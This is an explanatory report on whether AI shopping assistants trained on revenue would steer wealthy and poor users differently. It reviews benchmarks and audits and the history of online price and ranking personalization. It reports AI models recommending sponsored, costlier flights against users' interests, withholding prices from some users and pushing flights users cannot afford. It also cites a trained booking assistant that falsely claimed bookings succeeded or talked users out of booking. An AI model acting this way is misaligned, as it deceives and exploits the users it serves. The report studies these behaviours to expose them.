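Researchers have also trained language models on records of real sales conversations, though for tasks other than selling. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, used 11,627 calls from a European telecommunications company. Their version of GPT-4.1 reads the transcript during a call and decides whether the salesperson should give up. On recorded calls not used in training, a version that could end calls after 60 or 90 seconds kept 130 of the 132 sales and cut total calling time by 36%. The researchers estimate that using the saved time for new calls would raise sales by 33%.

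The salespeople tended to wait for an obvious phrase such as "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which rarely came early. The model detected subtler signs that a call was unlikely to end in a sale. This is evidence from real customers that the first minute or so of a conversation can reveal who is unlikely to buy, but it doesn't show whether the conversation can also reveal what they can afford.

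Manzoor and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because they consider it unstable, sensitive to its settings and expensive. They instead worked out when it would have been best to end each past call and trained the model to imitate those decisions. A deployer could also train a shopping assistant by imitation, and that might produce segmentation too. Suppose a model recommends each of the two rooms half the time to everyone, and the deployer trains it to imitate only the conversations that ended in a booking. Well-off users book the expensive room 50% of the time when it is recommended and the cheap one 60% of the time, so the expensive room would appear in 45% of their training conversations. Other users book the rooms 10% and 60% of the time, so it would appear in only 14% of theirs. After one round of training, the model would recommend the expensive room to well-off users about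 three times as often as to the others, even though the deployer never counted commissions. With many more rounds, the expensive room would disappear for both groups, but much sooner for poorer users.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto trains a model on actual purchases. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a small language model that reads transcripts of sales conversations alongside 47 other details about each potential customer, including demographics. It ranks potential customers so that sales staff can contact the most promising first. The reward is positive only if the person places an order within 30 days, and it is larger if the order comes quickly and the model had ranked that person near the top.

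Zhang compared this system with a version that stopped learning at the start of a 160-day test involving 280 sales staff in two provinces. Staff who used the version that kept learning won 4.7% more orders in one province and 8.7% more in the other. The model segments customers by how likely they are to buy, and staff then give some of them more attention. It could favour wealthier people, since its inputs include demographic data, but the test did not measure who received the attention.

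### The untested combination

None of these experiments trained an assistant on revenue while varying wealth cues and keeping prices fixed. Liu and colleagues trained a seller on money, but it set its own prices and learned about buyers only through bargaining. Williams and colleagues varied personal traits but rewarded approval. Lei supplied an income band but didn't train the sellers, and Zhang trained on real orders, but people did the selling.

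Training on revenue would probably produce segmentation, since each part of the process has worked separately. A model can learn to match products to buyers when money is its only training signal, and it can learn to treat a small group differently because of how that group responds. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. An unknown share of the gain in *Learning to Sell* came from raising prices for everyone, and an assistant that can't set prices would have to get all of its gain from its choice of products and words.

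### What slows learning down

Purchases may be too rare for a small deployer to learn from. At the booking rates in the example, a deployer that tried each of the two rooms equally often would need about 90 conversations in total to tell which room earns more from each group. This assumes the differences must reach twice their standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Only about 1.5% of Li Auto's potential customers place an order. If bookings were similarly rare, with every rate in the example divided by 40, the deployer would need about 6,000 conversations. A popular assistant could collect that many quickly. Actual training would need more, because it involves many cues and many ways of wording a reply.

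Training also wastes many attempts when purchases are rare. The method Bergemann and colleagues used runs the same negotiation eight times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. If all eight earn the same, the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of a sale and sales were the only source of reward, about 89% of groups would contain no sale.

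Real customers can't have the same conversation eight times either. A deployer can instead compare different customers, as Zhang's system does, or train on simulated buyers. Simulated buyers are fast and cheap, but they could teach the assistant a stereotype. If a language model plays executives who always choose the expensive hotel, the assistant will learn to offer it to executives, whether or not real ones would book it.

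Delayed feedback is another obstacle. Zhang's system updates only once a month because it waits 30 days for orders. In one province, staff using it won 5.9% fewer orders on average than the comparison group over roughly the first 70 days, before they pulled ahead. A company that judged the system after two months might have abandoned it. Hotel bookings usually happen faster than car purchases, but guests can still cancel weeks later.

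The reward is also noisy, because customers buy for reasons that have nothing to do with the seller. Zhang points out that an order reflects both the customer's interest and the salesperson's effort, so a model trained on orders learns a mixture of the two. If Ana had already decided on the €310 hotel before she opened the chat, the assistant would get credit for a sale it hadn't caused.

A penalty for drifting from the original model also slows learning, but it doesn't specifically protect small groups. The penalty applies to each conversation separately, so changing the replies in 2% of conversations brings a fiftieth of both the penalty and the extra reward from making the same change in all of them. The balance between the two stays the same. Developers also choose the penalty's strength. Bergemann and colleagues set it ten times lower for their larger model than for their smaller one,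 and Liu and colleagues didn't use one.

Long conversations have been another obstacle. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but training was so unstable that harmful behaviour increased no more than it did over one or two turns. Two years later, Liu and colleagues successfully trained a seller over seven messages, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

Developers can also try to prevent harmful behaviour directly, with mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this had little effect on the chatbot therapist even when such examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. For an assistant that booked tickets, this filter kept it from learning to claim that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk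 users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel.

Segmentation by wealth might be even harder to filter out, since each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would find a €310 hotel recommended to a business traveller in one and a €95 hotel recommended to a shift worker in another. It would have to compare conversations to detect the pattern.

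## How current assistants treat users who seem rich or poor

A deployer that trains an assistant on revenue starts with a model that probably already treats rich and poor users differently. Researchers have measured this in existing models, sometimes telling them about sponsors and sometimes giving them no commercial goal. Most models recommend more expensive options to users who seem rich, but a few promote sponsors more to users who seem poor. None of these tests trained a model on revenue, so they can't measure how much that training would change the advice.

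### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking website. The instructions named three sponsoring airlines and encouraged, but did not require, the model to favour them. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user status.

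A short description hinted at the user's status. High-status users included a neurosurgeon and a partner at a consulting firm, while low-status users included a warehouse worker and a hospital care aide. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to high-status users 64.1% of the time and to low-status users 48.6% of the time.

The gap varied widely between models. It was widest for DeepSeek-R1, at 97% against 35%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, at 65% against 8%. (The paper's main text gives other figures for Gemini, but only this pair, from an appendix, matches the reported gap of 57 percentage points.) Claude 4.5 Opus had a gap of two points, and three weaker models slightly favoured high-status users, by nine points at most.

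Reasoning before answering widened the gap. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to high-status users by 17.5 percentage points on average. The rate for low-status users fell by 9.0 points, although that change wasn't statistically significant. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to take the user's job into account. The exception was Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight with reasoning, so its overall rate of 28% comes entirely from trials without reasoning.

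Newer models don't necessarily have smaller gaps between users who seem rich and users who seem poor. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the sponsored flight to low-status users 62% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model. For high-status users, the rate fell only from 78% to 65%, so the gap widened from 16 to 57 percentage points.

Part of the gap may reflect why users were travelling rather than how rich they seemed. Most low-status users were travelling to deal with an urgent problem, such as a relative's care, while most high-status users were travelling for pleasure. A model might favour the cheap flight for someone in a family emergency, whatever that person earns. Some low-status descriptions, such as being on probation in a new job, are also weak evidence of poverty.

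*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on ten open-weight models that Wu and colleagues hadn't used. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them, at 21 to 24 points. The replication reused the original requests, so it can't separate wealth from urgency either.

### Restraint or revenue

Wu and colleagues then added two figures to the test: the user's total wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission on the sponsored flight, at 1%, 10% or 20% of its price. They fitted this equation to each model's choices:

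log-odds of a sponsored recommendation = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. β measures how much less likely the model is to recommend it when the extra cost is large relative to the user's wealth, and γ measures how strongly the model responds to the commission in dollars. Each of the last two terms is divided by its standard deviation, which makes β and γ comparable.

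| Model, with reasoning | α, as a probability | β (user's benefit) | γ (commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 2.57 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 66% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3 Next | 80% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 100% | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Median of 22 models | 55% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

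Reducing the relative cost to the user by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 1.7, using the median cost coefficient (β). Raising the commission by one standard deviation multiplies those odds by only about 1.07, using the median commission coefficient (γ). The coefficients for Claude and Grok mean little, because one never recommended the sponsored flight and the other almost always did.

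Assistants give poorer users fewer sponsored recommendations, which looks more like restraint towards those users than a calculation about revenue. Revenue could in principle explain the gap, since poorer users are less likely to buy an expensive ticket. But a model maximizing revenue would also recommend sponsored tickets more often when the commission was higher. The commission on a $1,350 ticket is $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%, so the higher rate would justify a much greater risk of losing the sale. Most models' recommendations barely changed between the two rates.

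Revenue still matters because the deployer's request to favour sponsors gives the model a reason to recommend the worse deal, which can mean the neurosurgeon pays about $750 more for an equivalent flight. The request probably makes the model more likely to recommend the expensive flight, and signs that the user is poor probably make it less likely to. The tests included no version without sponsors, so they don't measure the size of the request's effect.

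This reading is tentative, because the equation fits the choices loosely. With reasoning, only three of the 22 models scored above 0.11 on McFadden's R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the added terms explain nothing. Wu and colleagues also point out that models with a high baseline have little room to respond to a larger commission. Even the restraint isn't universal, since β was negative for five of 19 models without reasoning.

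### Flights the user can't afford

In another test, the user had enough money for the cheaper flight but not for the sponsored one. The models still recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3% of the time. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the average rose to 31.5%. In that case, Grok-4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to low-status users 93.3% of the time.

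In this last test, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight 84% of the time to high-status users who couldn't pay for either flight, although it had rarely recommended it to low-status users in the main experiment. It seems to have given a prestigious job more weight than the money the user had. A surgeon may be able to borrow the fare, but the same tendency could lead an assistant to ignore direct evidence that a user is short of money.

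### Changing the instructions

Instructing a model to serve only the customer doesn't reliably solve the problem. With that instruction, many models in Wu and colleagues' tests recommended fewer sponsored flights, but differences between high-status and low-status users remained. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended them more often in almost every case, sometimes more than 90% of the time.

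Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* added a sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across the ten open-weight models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, so any remaining gap between users who seem rich and poor would be small. But there were only two flights to compare, and the model had already received both. Asking for a table may help less if the assistant's search tool has left out the cheaper options.

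### When poorer users get the harder sell

Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular unsponsored flight, then checked whether the model brought up the sponsored alternative. With reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick did so for 53% of low-status users and 31% of high-status users. The figures for Qwen-3 Next were almost the same, at 55% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro instead brought it up more often for high-status users (93%) than for low-status users (66%).

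Qwen-3 Next also sometimes left out the prices when it mentioned the sponsored flight. With reasoning enabled, it omitted them from 29% of these replies to low-status users and from none to high-status users. This is worse for people with little money, who hear about the expensive flight more often and are less likely to learn what it costs.

However, the pattern depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Without reasoning, Qwen-3 Next mentioned the sponsored flight to nearly everyone and hid prices more often from high-status users than from low-status users (49% vs. 17%). Llama-4 Maverick still mentioned the flight more often to low-status users than to high-status users (94% vs. 81%). Neither model follows a simple rule such as "sell harder to the poor", and a deployer could reverse which group gets the harder sell by changing the reasoning setting.

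### Unequal advice without a sponsor

The experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues test the effect of wealth more cleanly, because rich and poor users made identical requests and there were no sponsors. The researchers created 32 users by combining two versions of each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each model recommended five flights from a fixed list of 200. The table shows how much more, on average, the flights recommended to users with strong finances cost than those recommended to users with weak finances.

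| Model | Full profile | Finances withheld | Employment withheld | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $1 | $220 | $220 | $55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |

The gap between users who seemed rich and users who seemed poor could be larger when the assistant had less information about them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two of the ten emails in a user's inbox, it opened the two about finances in 97% of trials. When it read the whole inbox, the other eight emails probably weakened the influence of those two.

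Withholding the financial attribute almost eliminated the gap, but deleting income data might not work in practice, because real users' jobs and addresses are proxies for their wealth. In the study, the researchers combined the attributes so that finances were unrelated to employment or neighbourhood, and half of the financially troubled users were executives or senior professionals.

Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to richer users. Compared with recommendations made when the model had no information about the user, flights recommended to richer users cost $85 more, and those recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Health insurance plans cost $172 a month more for richer users and $14 a month less for poorer users.

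When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest gap overall, so a model that tailors strongly by default can still follow a clear instruction to save money. When users stated a maximum price, the gap almost disappeared for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

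Advice about education shows a similar pattern. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Mistral recommended universities with 41% lower reputation scores to users who seemed to come from a lower social class. Recommending a cheaper university may be sensible, but it could also keep a student from applying for a scholarship at a better one.

### How people phrase their questions

Sending identical requests isolates how a model responds to a user's background, but people from different backgrounds ask different questions. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each simulated year, they took a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its financial details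 with the simulated person's, and converted GPT-5.2's reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

The simulation was run separately with requests from different groups, keeping random events such as job losses and market returns the same. Women's requests led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than men's, a difference of about $60,000. Requests from people with low financial literacy also led to 4.1% less wealth than requests from people with high literacy. Both gaps arose mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting a smaller share of savings into stocks and other risky assets.

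To measure how much GPT-5.2 itself contributed to the gender difference in recommended stock holdings, the researchers added statements such as "I am a man" at random to requests that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from how men and women wrote their requests, and one-third from the model responding differently to the stated gender. According to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), the researchers can't tell whether that third reflects bias or reasonable assumptions about women's longer lives and attitudes to risk.

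The study didn't compare rich and poor users, but its method suggests that the other experiments could miss part of the difference in the advice these groups actually get. If rich and poor people also phrase their requests differently, a test that gives both groups the same words won't capture the effect of that phrasing.

### Inferences that models don't use

A model can identify a user as rich or poor without changing its advice. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances but hardly used them when recommending flights, with a price gap of just $13 between richer and poorer users. In an informal test of newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from remarks about boarding school and double shifts that one user's income was roughly ten times another's, but the salaries it recommended to them differed by only about 2%. Claude Opus 5 showed the same general pattern.

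In the same informal test, small differences in writing style did change recommendations for books and travel. Developers may have trained models to avoid unequal treatment where it looks like discrimination, as with salaries, but not where it looks like helpful personalization. If so, that training would offer shoppers little protection.

### Auditing the products people use

Tests of models through developers' interfaces (APIs) may not show what ordinary users see. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to Google's AI Overviews and to the public websites and APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini. For the same question, ChatGPT's API and public site shared only 12.0% of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The researchers couldn't confirm that ChatGPT's API and public site used the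 same model, but an auditor faces the same uncertainty.

Priyanshu and colleagues tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models through APIs with their own search tools, so the public versions might have larger or smaller gaps between users who seem rich and users who seem poor. The audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues can't show which, because it used logged-out sessions with no history and didn't vary the user's background.

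Replies also varied when nothing about the user changed. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the product, one of the three replies differed from the other two in whether it called a product the best. A single pair of replies to Ana and Ben is therefore very weak evidence about segmentation, and an auditor would need to repeat each request many times to separate the effect of wealth cues from random variation.

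The audit's logged-out sessions may also understate how much live assistants can tailor their advice, because they ended after the first reply. Among replies that recommended a product or brand, 82% of ChatGPT's, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of AI Overviews' asked the user a question to narrow down the choice. A real shopper might answer with a budget, an occasion or a reaction to a price, which the assistant could use in its next recommendation.

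## What online sellers have done with data on ability to pay

Online sellers have had data on what their customers can afford for more than two decades, and they have the same financial reason to use it as companies that deploy commercially tuned assistants. What sellers have done with this data is probably the best guide to what those companies will choose to do. Researchers and journalists have found much more tailoring of which products customers see than of the price of a given product, and several sellers stopped soon after the public found out.

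### Orbitz and the Mac users

Orbitz is the clearest case of an online seller using a sign of wealth to steer customers. Mattioli reported in *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* that the company found Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night on hotels than PC users, when its average booking was around $100 a night. Mac users were also 40% more likely to book a four- or five-star hotel. Average household income was $98,560 for Mac owners and $74,452 for PC owners, but Orbitz didn't need to know that because it had learned from bookings what Mac users would pay for hotels.

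In 2012, The Wall Street Journal ran the same hotel searches on Orbitz from a Mac and a PC. Hotels on the first page of results were about 11% more expensive on the Mac for Miami Beach and 13% more expensive for Baton Rouge. The results were the same for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston. Orbitz said that it never showed the same room to different users at different prices, so the difference came only from steering Mac users toward more expensive options.

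The order of the results mattered because few customers booked beyond the first page. Justia Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012) quotes Orbitz's chief executive, Barney Harford, as saying that 90% of customers booked a hotel from the first page, 50% booked one of the top five and 25% booked the first. That page typically listed 25 hotels, many more than a chat reply would.

Orbitz used other cues too, assuming that visitors from Kayak, which compares offers from many travel sites, might care more about price than visitors from the review site TripAdvisor. Each cue was crude and had only some influence on the ranking. An assistant that knows about Ana's board meeting already has better evidence than Orbitz had from her choice of computer.

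### Staples and the distance to a rival

Staples, an American office-supply chain, varied its online prices from one visitor to another. In late 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that the Staples website showed some visitors a Swingline stapler for $15.79 and others the same stapler for $14.29, according to Consumerist's *Staples.com & Others Charge You Different Prices Based On Where You Live* (2012). Visitors tended to see the lower price if they were within about 20 miles of an Office Depot or OfficeMax, the company's two main rivals.

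The Journal also tested local income, race and population, but distance to a rival's store was the best predictor. mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people* (2013) quotes the Journal's estimate that it appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern. Shoppers in poorer areas still tended to see higher prices. The Verge's *Retailers adjusting online prices depending on income and location* (2012) reports that average household income was about $59,900 in the areas with discounts and $48,700 in the areas with higher prices. Income and prices did not match closely, since Manhattan and the Bronx both regularly saw higher prices. Staples attributed the differences to costs such as rent and labor and declined to comment on income.

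In *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, Seim and Sinkinson (2016) examined the Journal's data, which covered 20 simulated visits for each of about 42,000 ZIP codes. Staples showed each visitor one of two prices at random, and the odds of seeing the higher one depended on the ZIP code. The average price therefore varied by area, but two neighbours could still see different prices. When Seim and Sinkinson checked 268 products themselves, 130 had two prices, which differed by 8% on average.

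In their model, customers who live far from a rival's store are more likely to be loyal to Staples, so discounts for them win few extra sales. This pricing segments customers by how easily they can go elsewhere, which can hurt poor people even if the seller knows nothing about their income. An assistant trained to increase revenue could learn a similar pattern from conversation. For example, someone looking for a hotel who writes that the last bus has gone has few other hotels to choose from and probably has no car.

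### What the audits found

Journalists revealed the Orbitz and Staples cases. Academic researchers have audited sites more widely, usually by sending each site the same request from several computers that differ in one respect.

In *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* (2012), Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues checked 600 products from 200 online sellers. A shopper's browser and operating system made no difference to prices. Location did affect the prices of Amazon's e-books, some computer games and Staples' office supplies, although licensing costs or local competition could explain that.

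To test the effect of apparent wealth, researchers trained two browser profiles for seven days, one by visiting sites that sold luxury goods and the other by visiting discount and price-comparison sites. They found no product that cost more for the affluent profile, but some sites showed that profile more expensive products. Google suggested headphones to it that cost four times as much on average as those it suggested to the budget profile. On Cheaptickets, a travel site, the top ten hotels shown to the affluent profile were 15% more expensive on average, and in some cases 50% more.

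Hannak and colleagues later pointed out that this method can mistake noise for personalization, because two identical searches can return different results when a site is updating its stock or testing a new design. They ran every search from two identical blank browsers as well, and counted a difference as personalization only if it exceeded the difference between those two. They also confirmed by hand that Cheaptickets shuffled its hotels at random, so some of the 15% might be noise. Random shuffling shouldn't consistently favour expensive hotels for one profile, though.

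A 2014 audit of 16 sites began with 300 real users and found some personalization on nine of the sites. One user saw a hotel at $633, while two blank browsers used for comparison both saw it at $565. The researchers couldn't tell what caused these differences, so they created accounts that differed in one feature at a time.

| Site | What changed the results | Price of a given product | Products shown |
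|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Being logged in | About $12 lower on 5% of hotels | Slightly different, not more expensive |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | Random assignment | No difference found | More expensive hotels first for some groups |
| Travelocity | Using an iPhone or iPad | About $15 lower on 5% of hotels | Different order, not more expensive |
| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | No difference found | Different order, unrelated to price |
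| Home Depot | Using a phone | About $0.41 higher on 6% of products (Android) | More expensive |

The experiment with past bookings comes closest to a test of ability to pay. Every night for a week, the researchers booked the most expensive hotel room from one account and the cheapest from another, at average prices of $329 and $108. They did the same with rental cars. Only Priceline changed the order of its search results, and the new order wasn't related to price. The sites had clear evidence of who the big spenders were, but none seemed to use it to steer them. A longer booking history might have had more effect, and the random tests at Expedia and Hotels.com could have hidden a small effect.

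The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) covered 160 sites in eight countries. Shoppers looked for televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets. The study found that 61% of all the sites, and 92% of those selling airline tickets, personalized the ranking of their offers. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of comparisons, with a median difference of less than 1.6%, and personalization didn't consistently raise or lower them.

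The study behind the 61% figure varied how shoppers reached a site, what browser or device they used and what they had done online before, so the figure doesn't measure steering by wealth. The study also found no systematic tendency for the top-ranked products to be more expensive. Most of these sites evidently tailored their rankings, but the study gives little reason to think they did so by ability to pay.

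Other audits that looked only at prices mostly found no personalization. A separate paper published by the OECD (2018) lists investigations by British and French authorities that found no evidence of personalized prices. It also describes an experiment in which 66 simulated users checked 25 airlines twice a day for three weeks and found no evidence either. An audit can only detect a response to the cues it varies, so these results don't rule out personalized pricing, but they suggest that it was rare, or too small to notice, even though sellers could already do it.

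### What personalized prices were worth

Sellers may have held back because the data weren't worth much. The economist Benjamin Shiller tested this with records of Americans' web browsing in 2006, when Netflix rented DVDs by post. Shiller estimated that Netflix could have raised profit by about 13% by setting individual prices from people's browsing histories, but by well under 1% from demographic data alone. Netflix never charged these prices, so the figures depend on a statistical model of who would have subscribed. Still, the gap suggests that sellers gain more from seeing what people do than from knowing their age or income.

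In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) tested personalized prices on real customers of ZipRecruiter, a site where employers pay to advertise jobs. They first offered customers randomly chosen prices and used the results to train a model of how demand depended on customers' characteristics. They then used the model to produce a price for each customer and tested its predictions on new customers in a second experiment.

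The company had been charging everyone too little. Moving to the best single price would raise expected profit by 55%, and personalizing prices would raise it a further 19%, for a total gain of 86% over profit at the original price. Almost two-thirds of the gain therefore needed no information about individual customers. In *PrefBench*, too, a simple rule that opened with a high price for everyone earned more than models that knew each buyer's income band.

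More than 60% of ZipRecruiter's customers would benefit from personalized prices, but customers as a group would lose, because those who paid more would lose more than the others saved. Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* calls the overall loss slight.

The 19% is a more realistic guide to what a seller might gain than the 23% in the earlier example of two hotel rooms, which assumed perfect cues and used made-up booking rates. It isn't a forecast for an assistant, however, because an assistant can't set prices as ZipRecruiter did. It can persuade customers and choose what to offer them.

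### Price tests since 2025

Tools for tailoring prices are now easy to buy. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that companies selling such tools had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing retailers (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*). Some of these clients may not charge personalized prices, because the same tools can tailor promotions. As of October 2026, it was still unclear how widely businesses used personal data in this way.

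In December 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union revealed that the grocery delivery service Instacart was running tests that showed shoppers different prices for identical products from the same store. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to groups at random and hadn't used their personal information. It then ended the tests.

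If that account is right, Instacart wasn't segmenting anyone by ability to pay. But a seller would also use random prices to learn how to do so. Dubé and Misra's first experiment randomized prices too, and their model learned from the resulting data whom to charge more. A company that records who bought what in a random price test can later look for the customers who didn't mind the higher price. A deployer that tries different recommendations at random would collect similar data about steering, even if nobody had planned to use it that way.

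Two other recent cases involved neither random groups nor income. California prosecutors alleged that Target's app raised prices once shoppers entered a store. Target agreed to pay $5 million and to stop using location technology to increase prices, but maintained that it hadn't personalized them. Like Staples' distance rule, the alleged practice charged people more when it was harder for them to go elsewhere. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) reports that Washington Post subscribers learned that an algorithm was setting their prices. They found out only because New York had begun to require companies to disclose this.

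### Why many sellers charge everyone the same

Many large retailers do less with their data than a profit-maximizing seller would. In a 2019 paper, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American grocery, drugstore and general-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although some stores serve much richer customers than others. They estimated that the median chain gives up about $16 million a year in profit by doing so. People in the industry often attributed the uniform prices to managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image.

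The single posted price is also a long-standing custom. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* (2026) traces it to the 1860s, when John Wanamaker introduced fixed prices in a Philadelphia department store. Companies that appear to break the custom can quickly face complaints. In 2000, Amazon charged some customers $3 to $4 more than others for a DVD, according to slides by Hannak and colleagues. Customers noticed when they compared prices, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the experiment a mistake.

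These complaints are about fairness as well as money. The OECD warns that hidden personalized pricing can make a market seem unfair and discourage people from buying in it. In the European Commission's survey of about 23,000 people, 28% worried that personalized pricing would make them pay more. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, responded to such worries in September 2026 by promising, "We price the product, not the person."

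Sellers who segment prices also face practical obstacles. A customer who gets a low price can buy for someone who would be charged more, although few people would bother to save $3 on a DVD. Comparison shopping is a stronger restraint. Staples cut its prices where a rival was close, and Mikians and colleagues found that Shoplet, an online seller of office supplies, charged 23% less on average when visitors arrived through a price-comparison site. Both sellers still charged customers different prices, but comparison shopping lowered prices for the people most likely to look elsewhere.

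### Whether these restraints apply to a private conversation

Most of these restraints limit changes to a product's price, and steering doesn't change that price. A deployer could keep Walmart's promise as worded and still have its assistant show Ana only the €310 hotel. Resale wouldn't help her either, because Ben has no discount to pass on.

Managers' inertia is also a weak protection. A chain that wants different prices in different stores needs someone to propose them, defend them and keep them up to date. An assistant trained on revenue can learn whom to steer without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Staples' history suggests that uniform pricing doesn't automatically spread to new ways of selling. Seim and Sinkinson found little variation in prices between the physical stores of the three office-supply chains while Staples was varying its online prices by ZIP code.

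Fear of bad publicity has been more effective, since it probably helped end the practices at Orbitz, Amazon and Instacart. But in all three cases, outsiders could compare two screens and see differences between results that should have matched. Ana and Ben would have no such results to compare, because they wrote different messages, and even identical messages can get different replies, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found.

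Journalists investigating Orbitz could also ask the people who had designed the ranking, and Orbitz's executives confirmed the practice. If an assistant learned from a revenue reward to segment its users, its deployer might not know and might honestly deny it. Auditors who send many matched requests, as Priyanshu and colleagues did, would then be the main risk of exposure. That risk might deter a large deployer that researchers test regularly, but a small retailer's assistant could easily escape attention.

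People seem to mind steering a little less than personalized prices. In the European Commission's survey, 25% of people saw no benefit in personalized rankings, compared with 32% for personalized prices. One Orbitz customer with a MacBook told Mattioli that the company's targeting of Mac users was clever and that she was fine with it as long as she could sort by price, which a chat reply rarely allows. People might expect more loyalty from an assistant that talks like an adviser than from a page of search results, so discovering the steering might make them angrier. But they would have to discover it first, and most participants in the Commission's experiment didn't recognize personalization even on an ordinary web page. Only 29% correctly reported a personalized ranking when the site didn't clearly disclose it, and about 40% when it did.

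Ana can easily check the price of the €310 hotel elsewhere, but this doesn't help, because it costs €310 there too. To protect herself, she would have to search for hotels the assistant never mentioned, and she was using the assistant to avoid that search.

Sellers may also have held back because they lacked the right data. Mikians and colleagues observed in 2012 that the companies tracking people across the web, such as the advertising network DoubleClick, didn't sell products, while large online shops didn't track people across the web. An assistant that remembers past conversations and recommends products combines personal data with a role in selling. Older audits that found no personalized prices are therefore weaker evidence about assistants than about the websites they tested.

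### Agents that compare on the user's behalf

Assistants could also make comparison much easier for buyers. In an early version of this idea, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013) used a browser extension to collect the prices that many people saw, so that nobody had to run all the checks alone. An AI agent working for Ana could go further by opening new conversations with the hotel assistant without mentioning the board meeting, and collecting every hotel it names.

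Ana's agent can find the €95 hotel with much less effort than it would take to prove that the assistant segments its users. Suppose the assistant mentions the hotel in 40% of its replies to people like Ana and in 60% of its replies to people who give no wealth cues. An auditor would need around 96 conversations, half of each kind, before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. If Ana's agent holds three conversations without any wealth cues, the chance that at least one mentions the hotel is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

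If enough people used such agents, deployers would earn very little by hiding cheap products. Competition could even push assistants to show everyone the same full list, because an agent would detect missing products. This is the best reason to expect steering by ability to pay to fade as AI improves, and it is strongest for standard products such as hotel rooms, which agents can easily compare.

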